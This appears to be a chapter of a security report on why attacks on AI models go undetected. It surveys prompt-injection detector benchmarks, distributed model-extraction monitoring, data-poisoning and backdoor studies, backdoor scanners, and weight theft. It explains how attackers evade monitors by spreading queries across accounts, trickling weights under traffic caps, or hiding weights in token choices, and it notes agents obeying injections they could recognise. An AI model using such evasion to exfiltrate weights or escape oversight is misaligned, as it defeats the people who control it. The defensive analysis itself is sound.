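Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the material they would screen inside an agent, mainly tool outputs. Liu replayed the tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, first unchanged and then with injected instructions, so it was certain which outputs were harmless. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught when their thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

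| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score and put it in front of an agent like AgentDojo's would miss almost every injection. The training data explains much of the difference. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, while the Horizon-Labs detector shares no data with any of the three sets but learned from inputs that look like an agent's. PIGuard also gave its highest score to the harmless message "Password updated", and at its default threshold its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks. Liu also tested two general language models as judges, telling them what the user had asked for. They caught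 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent sets, fewer than the best specialised detectors.

Even these figures are optimistic. Liu chose each threshold using the test data, which a company could not do in advance, and used fixed attacks rather than attackers who adapt to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks for most of them.

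The strongest general models catch more but raise too many alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, mostly on injections that a browser agent had met on real websites. Each page with an injection was paired with a matching page without one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages, depending on page format, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 96% of the attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of the harmless pages but caught fewer than 81% of the attacks. A much smaller detector, trained for the study on such pairs, did better overall than either model. It caught at least 91% of the attacks and flagged 1% to 7% of the harmless pages, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same collection as the test.

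Models also followed injections that they could recognise as attacks. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the attack when asked separately whether the page contained one. An agent may therefore carry out an instruction it could have identified as malicious, and raise no alarm because nobody asked it to check.

False alarms tend to affect some people more than others. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector catches more attacks and falls as it raises more false alarms. The detector still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security in one test set. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. But a company's security staff write prompts like these every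 day, and they would also have to review the alarms.

### Ten thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. If a service receives 10 million queries a day, 10 of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless queries will raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. The next table keeps the 99% detection rate and varies the false-alarm rate.

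| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 50% |

Checking 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 100 people a full working day. If the company's staff can check only 200 alarms a day and pick them at random, they will see about one of the roughly 50 real attacks the service receives every five days.

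For half its alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only one harmless query in a million, and ordinary tests are too small to show that it does. Prompt Guard 2, for example, raised no false alarms on the 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench. But a detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless text would have about a 5% chance of passing that test, and it would raise 20,000 false alarms a day on our service.

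The 10 attacks a day are an assumption, but Chen and colleagues' data gives an idea of the problem in practice. Over about a year, the browser agent's own classifier flagged roughly 603,000 pages as possible injections. The researchers added pages that matched a list of suspicious patterns and removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957. They then had three leading models judge each page twice and kept those with at least four votes out of six. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, about nine in ten of its flags would have been false. The voting models make mistakes too, and the four-vote rule probably excluded some real injections, but it would have to have excluded a very large number for most of the classifier's flags to be correct.

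A company can avoid reading flagged inputs by letting the detector block them automatically. This may stop the attack, but false alarms then block harmless requests too. And if nobody examines the blocked inputs, the company still doesn't learn that someone attacked it.

A much larger share of alarms are real when attacks are common. If 1% of the 10 million queries were malicious, the detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. Spam filters benefit from this because spam makes up a large share of all email.

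### Extraction and membership inference

An evasion attack or a prompt injection puts something malicious into a single input, but an extraction query can be an ordinary maths problem, so the attack can be detected only by looking at many queries together. *PRADA* (2018), an early detector based on this idea, measures how much one client's queries differ from one another. Queries chosen to extract as much information as possible tend to be spaced differently from ordinary ones.

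The likelihood ratio shows how such evidence builds up. For a given query, it is the probability that an extractor would send it divided by the probability that an ordinary user would. A ratio of 1 means that the query tells us nothing. Suppose each of the extractor's queries has a ratio of 1.01, which would be the case if they all shared some feature that just over 99% of ordinary queries also have. One such query is almost worthless as evidence. But the ratios of independent queries multiply, so 1,000 of them from one account give

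1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000.

An ordinary user would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of sending 1,000 queries in a row that all had the feature. The probability that this account belongs to an extractor also depends on the base rate. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an extractor, a ratio of 21,000 raises that probability to about 17%, enough to justify a closer look.

The attacker can prevent this by spreading the same 1,000 queries over more accounts.

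| Accounts | Queries from each | Likelihood ratio for each account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.01 |

In the last row no account looks suspicious, although the log contains the same queries. Anyone who knew which 1,000 accounts belonged together could multiply their ratios and get 21,000 again. Real queries would vary, and near-copies would count for less than independent queries, but detecting the attack would still require linking the accounts.

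Membership inference is also hard to spot. Someone who wants to know whether a neighbour's record was in the hospital's training data submits that record to the model, as a doctor treating the neighbour would. A monitor might find the pattern left by an attacker who tests thousands of records, but an attacker interested in one person may need only a few queries, which leave very little evidence to combine.

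A provider that can't link accounts through payment details or network addresses can still look for unusual patterns in its overall traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats each batch of queries as a mixture, (1 − ρ)*P*_b + ρ*P*_a, where *P*_b is the distribution of ordinary queries, *P*_a is the distribution of the attacker's queries and ρ is the attacker's share of the batch. The detector compares the batch with past traffic and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The smaller ρ is, the more closely the batch resembles ordinary traffic.

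*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this kind of pooling on real chatbot conversations mixed with simulated extraction campaigns spread over 50 accounts. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns. Monitors that checked for groups of accounts with related queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When campaigns were disguised to look more like ordinary traffic, one version of the group monitor still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, while two others caught none.

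These results come from small populations in which the attacker held 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, an attacker with 50 accounts would hold 0.05%. When the attacker's share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

The main obstacle is that ordinary users also act in groups. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. When Khilar simulated a customer who used ten accounts to run a standard maths test on the model, the three main monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks. Khilar also proves that if there is a probability π in any given week that some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch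 the campaign with a probability of at most α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

The limit is most serious when attackers forward real customers' requests, as in one of the distillation campaigns of 2026. These queries come from ordinary users, so a monitor that checks only queries may have nothing to detect. Khilar did not simulate this case, and such traffic might still be detectable, for example if one account mixed many people's conversations.

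### What detectors do catch

Detectors do best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a set of simple text rules caught 97.8% of the attacks in one public collection, because most of them told the model outright to ignore its instructions. David C warns against relying on such rules, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. But the rules take few resources to run, and many attackers copy phrases they find online. Detectors trained on the kind of text they will screen, like the one from Horizon-Labs, also catch less obvious wording.

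High-volume abuse is also easier to find. An account that sends several hundred queries a day for months stands out whatever the queries contain, and thousands of accounts that use the same fixed prompt can be linked by it. Hiding can also reduce what an attacker gains. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each simulated campaign would have collected. The campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the model's maths score by at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one test, and an attacker who can hide queries among those of real customers might not face the same loss.

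David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works, and the failures may show up in the logs first. This only helps if the attacker practises on the company's own system and not on a private copy of the model.

The attacks that companies flag are probably cruder, larger or more familiar than the ones they miss. A company that flags only crude attacks therefore can't conclude that nobody is attempting more careful ones.

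## Why a tampered or stolen model looks normal

An attacker can also change or copy a model without sending it any unusual inputs. Any evidence is then in the model, its training data or the records of who had access to them. The usual check, running the model on test questions and counting the right answers, will probably reveal nothing.

### How a backdoor passes the tests

To build the road sign classifier whose trigger is a yellow sticker, an attacker adds photographs of stickered stop signs to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on all the examples together. Because the ordinary photographs still have correct labels, the model learns to read ordinary signs about as well as it would have without the attack. It can fit the labels on the stickered signs only by basing its answer on the sticker. A large network can learn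 both rules, and they rarely conflict because ordinary photographs hardly ever contain the sticker.

The owner then tests the model on photographs held out from training. None of them shows the sticker that triggers the backdoor, so the score is normal. If the trigger occurs in a share *p* of ordinary inputs, and the model otherwise behaves like a clean one, the backdoor can lower its accuracy by at most *p*.

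Suppose that the trigger occurs in one input per million and the test set has 10,000 inputs. The probability that the test set contains the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If an attacker's trigger appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, a test set would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of including it once. If the trigger did appear once in a test set of 10,000 inputs, the owner would see one extra error, which would lower a score of 95.00% to 94.99%. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by chance, so that no number of ordinary inputs would reveal it. The owner can't try every possible trigger either. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing a million of them a second would take roughly a billion years.

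Experiments also show that a tampered model can look normal. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 language models. They trained some of these to answer harmful requests that contained the token "pls" and to refuse the same requests without it. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of matching clean models. One of the four, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. That could be a warning sign, but someone who downloads a model seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

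### The 250-document study

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing web pages. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

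The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With some variations in the amount of clean data and three repetitions of each set-up, the researchers trained 72 models in total.

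A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model, followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

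The main experiment used gibberish because researchers can measure it in a raw model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor would survive that training, and when they continued training on clean data, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The number may not be quite constant either, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison varies with model size and over the course of training.

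*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining can survive into a finished agent. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's machines, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. The researchers ran each test request 32 times, and with this trigger the largest model issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests. It practically never did so on ordinary requests. After pretraining, the poisoned models had scored 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean model.

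This attack needed far more poisoned documents, about 500,000 or 0.1% of the training data. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters, the same number of documents worked on only 10.5% of requests. Hu and colleagues also tried that trigger with 2,500 documents, the smallest number they used and still ten times the 250 in the earlier study. In a single training run, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests.

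Clean training removes some backdoors but not others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but similar training hardly affected the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. One possible reason is that preference data mostly covers harmful conversations and includes little about computer commands. Adding clean examples to the poisoned data isn't a dependable remedy either. In one test in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), two small models adopted a planted persona in at most 8.3% of cases when the fine-tuning data included up to 1,000 clean examples, but in 71.9% and 77.3% of cases when it included 20,000.

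### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors missed by accuracy tests can't feasibly be found by examining the model more closely either. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn which small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, will guarantee approval.

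An honest firm would return a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest firm returns a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key *k*. With the key, it can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so unlimited computing power might still reveal the difference.

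Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the black-box setting, the bank can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce one. The firm builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find any input on which this model and the honest one give different answers. This works for every classifier, assuming there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

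In the white-box setting, the bank can also inspect all the weights and the training data. Here the main proof covers a simple type of network,

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ).

Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The vectors *g*ᵢ and numbers *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in *g*ᵢ and *x*. An honest firm draws the *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution. The dishonest firm draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity: ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, so a rejection becomes an approval.

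To tell the two distributions apart, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar proof for another small network assumes that sparse principal component analysis (here, finding a faint hidden direction in noisy data) is hard. In the lattice version, the firm can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with its random numbers. Checking the procedure and the data would not expose the tampering unless the bank also checked where the random numbers came from.

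The theorem shows that a skilled attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient test will find. It does not show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable, since a less careful attacker may still leave traces. The black-box construction does not hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights. The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of random features, whereas a language model has many layers and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training.

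Both constructions also need an attacker who trains the model or can rewrite it. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages has no control over the developer's random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors planted through poisoned data. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If *V* enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a successful attack means that the training procedure has learned *V* from those examples. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn *V* too. Kaneko's experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. The attacker could plant an easy secret rule and the defender could reconstruct it, but both failed with a cryptographically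 hard one. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a company that doesn't know it has a backdoor is unlikely to have any.

### Scanning language models

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to test how well backdoors can be found in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the programme's two main approaches. Weight analysis, which checks a model's weights for statistical oddities, is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, is slower but did better as models grew. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a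 phrase.

They also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without anyone intending it, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so finding a trigger does not show that somebody planted it.

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to reveal it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

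1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Score each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and makes the output more predictable and less like the normal answer.
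4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because in many of the models a fragment was enough to set off the backdoor.

Other scanners use different information. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour they feared. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights with those in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses a method that doesn't require access to the weights. The tester feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt to see whether it happens to produce the trigger.

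| Scanner | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights, and a fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, with no false alarms |
| Hughes and colleagues, token search | Weights, the feared behaviour, and the trigger among the candidates | Six base models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack |
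| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights, and comparable clean models | 50 backdoored and 6 clean in one run | Flagged all 50 and, after a correction, none of the clean ones |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only the ability to send prompts | Six open-weight models | Set off a backdoor from 23 of 120 pairs of prompt and model |

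Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are the most encouraging because the tester has to know so little. However, they found no false alarms among just 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For the models that wrote insecure code, the last step used a program that checks code for security flaws, so a tester who hadn't thought of that kind of harm could have missed the change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and warns against relying on it alone.

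The first step also fails if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of this step, without the rest of the scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor. The later steps would probably have struggled with so little relevant text.

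Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list for their token search themselves, so the result measures how well the search recognises a trigger, not how often a tester would come across one. Their automatic searches never found the trigger and turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead. On one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, which made the ranking meaningless. Before the correction, the comparison of weights flagged two of the six clean models because their developers had used a different learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights.

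All four studies planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to backdoors that a model learns from web pages much earlier in training, like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents.

A company can also try to detect a trigger when someone uses it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors that look for unusual processing inside the model as each input arrives. All of them did well on a simple trigger, but on one that depended on context, two standard detectors were close to guessing, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. If the trigger is rare, however, most alarms will probably be false, as they are when attacks make up a tiny share of queries. Hu and colleagues prefer to check an agent's commands before they run, because an agent has to issue a command to download a malicious program, whatever the trigger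 was.

### Checksums and the origin of data

Many companies also check where a model came from. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, a customer can compute the same code from the downloaded copy and compare the two. With a good method, any change to the file will almost certainly change the checksum, so this check detects edits made to the weights after the developer finished with them. But if the model learned the backdoor in training, the developer's original file already contains it, and the checksums match.

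A checksum can show that a web page used as training data has changed since the developer recorded it, but it can't reveal poison that the page already contained at that time.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and who handled it, can help a developer leave out doubtful sources. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. But trusted sites can also contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

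Filtering the documents by content is also difficult. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change that said a certain file path should lead to a certain command. A filter would also have to catch nearly all of the poison. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90%, 250 remain, which was enough in the gibberish experiment.

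Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This holds for a developer that keeps its data and has a reason to inspect it or the model. A customer who downloads the finished model usually has no access to the training data and must rely on the scanners.

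### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights leaves no trace in the model, because copying a file doesn't change it. The checksum and the model's answers stay the same. At the time of the theft, the only evidence is in access logs, which show which account opened the file and from which machine, and in network logs, which show how much data went where. Even these logs may look normal, because engineers routinely copy weights between machines, and a thief who uses an engineer's login can leave the same kind of entries.

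The owner's best chance of noticing a theft is the size of the file. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes and produces an obvious peak in traffic. But a thief who spreads the transfer over 30 days sends only 54 kilobytes per second, much less than a typical video stream, and can reduce that further by compressing the weights first.

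*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that servers that run models do a narrow and predictable job, so unusual transfers should be easier to spot than in an office network. It also discusses caps on outgoing data. A service that sends a million answers a day, each about 500 tokens long, produces roughly 2 gigabytes of text. With a daily cap at that level, a thief would need at least 70 days to send the uncompressed weights. A forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights, can help the owner recognise a stolen copy later, but it doesn't reveal the theft when it happens.

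A thief who controls a server that runs the model could also hide the weights in the model's answers. A language model often has several plausible choices for the next token, and the server can pick among them to encode the weights bit by bit while each answer still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring the answers for this by having a trusted server repeat the same prompts and compare the tokens.

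Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so a patient thief can stay within the normal variation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine weak evidence from many answers, as a monitor for model extraction does with queries. Their method keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs, provided that normal traffic continues to resemble the calibration traffic. They also tested an attacker who hides data only where two tokens are almost equally likely, which is harder to detect but limits how much the attacker can send.

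If nobody notices the transfer of a stolen model before the access and network logs expire, the owner may learn of the theft only if the copy turns up somewhere else.

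## Mistaking an attack for an ordinary failure

After someone notices that a model is behaving oddly, they still have to work out why. If engineers mistake an attack for a bug or bad data, they will probably fix the problem and close the case without reporting an attack.

A model's output doesn't show whether someone caused an error deliberately. When a road sign classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the wrong answer is the same whether snow covered the sign, the training data had too few worn signs, or an attacker put a yellow sticker on it.

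Models also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. A fraud model that checks a million payments a day and is right 99.5% of the time makes 5,000 mistakes a day, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 70. If criminals get 20 extra payments past the model in a day, the increase is too small to notice in the total.

Another ordinary cause is data drift, a change over time in a model's inputs, so that they no longer resemble its training data. Companies expect drift and use programs to detect it, but *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most of these programs treat drift as independent of the model in use. Criminals react to the model, so if a bank starts blocking large payments at night, they may send smaller ones in the afternoon. A drift detector will register this as a change in customers' habits. *Adversarial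 Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors can also miss some patterns of drift.

An attacker can also hide poisoning in real drift. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), poisoned records that arrive during a real change can pass for examples of the new pattern. Engineers often respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data, which in this case would include the poisoned records.

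Engineers who suspect an ordinary fault first are usually right. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in language model services. But such a study depends on the causes that engineers identified at the time, so an attack they mistook for a fault would be counted as a fault.

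People may disagree about whether an agent was attacked even when they know every step of what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a logged-in user it trusts. Whether this is a security incident depends on the threat model, meaning the designers' assumptions about who might attack and how. Harm can also arise from how components interact, even when each one works as intended.

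### What 139 practitioners had seen

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system, eight of them more than four times. The researchers then asked for a short description of the circumvention.

| What the reply described | Replies | Share of all respondents |
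|---|---|---|
| An attack specific to machine learning | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to a model | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Too little to tell | 9 | 6.5% |

Three of the five attacks in the first row were evasion. One respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. Two others described self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous routes, but both doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The other two attacks were poisoning. One respondent said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other said that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

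Excluding the two doubtful cases, three respondents (2.2%) had experienced an attack on a model. If those two cases and all nine vague replies also described such attacks, the total would be 14 (10.1%). The estimate varies almost fivefold depending on how we classify the unclear cases.

Answers to later questions show how similar attacks and accidents can look. A model at one respondent's company got worse because a single family of malware was too common in its data. The respondent called this "something kind of like a poisoning attack" but blamed a badly configured filter. Criminals had presumably written the malware to infect computers, not to damage the model, but the effect was much the same as deliberate poisoning. If nobody had found the fault in the filter, the company might reasonably have suspected an attack.

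Another respondent had seen users test different comments to learn what would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned. This looks like preparation for evasion, but the respondent mentioned it when asked about membership inference. Six of the respondents who considered evasion relevant said it was not a security issue. One suggested it might be overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new cases.

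The survey offers only weak evidence that people who know little about attacks on models recognise fewer of them. The 40 respondents who said they knew about such attacks were more worried about them, but the difference in how often they reported a circumvention could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). With only 24 positive answers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of 139, the true share who had encountered an attack specific to machine learning could have been anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The respondents all spoke English, and most worked for organisations in the United States or Europe. Thirty-five were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported.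 Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or that the subject didn't concern them, and one refused for confidentiality reasons.

The question also covered respondents' whole experience, so the answers don't give an annual rate. They predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the survey included no questions about prompt injection. The survey is useful evidence of how practitioners understood attacks at the time, but not of how common attacks are today.

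### Security teams and machine learning teams

Recognising an attack on a model takes knowledge of both security and machine learning, which companies often keep in separate teams. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews at 28 organisations, covering both model development and the security of the organisation's systems. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Twenty-two said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about their tools.

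Most security engineers could neither detect attacks on machine learning models nor respond to them. In ordinary software, the operating system logs events such as a new program starting, and analysts search these logs with detection rules that they share across companies. Machine learning systems had no equivalent, and Kumar and colleagues called them "illegible" to security analysts. If analysts suspected an attack, it was unclear whether to collect the model file, the training data, the queries or something else. Many also assumed that popular machine learning software was already secure against such attacks. One analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and ordinary malware.

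The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. These organisations probably had more security staff than most companies, so smaller companies were unlikely to be better prepared.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built models or prepared data for them. None monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or compared new data with the previous month's, which might reveal a crude attack by accident. Others relied on complaints from clients, and several did no monitoring at all.

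A data science manager in banking said their team had never worked on a project with the security team. Machine learning staff were also cut off from one another. Some data scientists didn't know how their colleagues collected or cleaned the data, and a data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. This matters for poisoning because the attacker tampers with the data during collection, but the damage occurs when the finished model is in use. A data engineer might notice a strange data source, a data scientist might notice a fall in accuracy, and a security analyst might notice an unusual login. Each of these has an ordinary explanation, and the three people may never tell one another what they saw.

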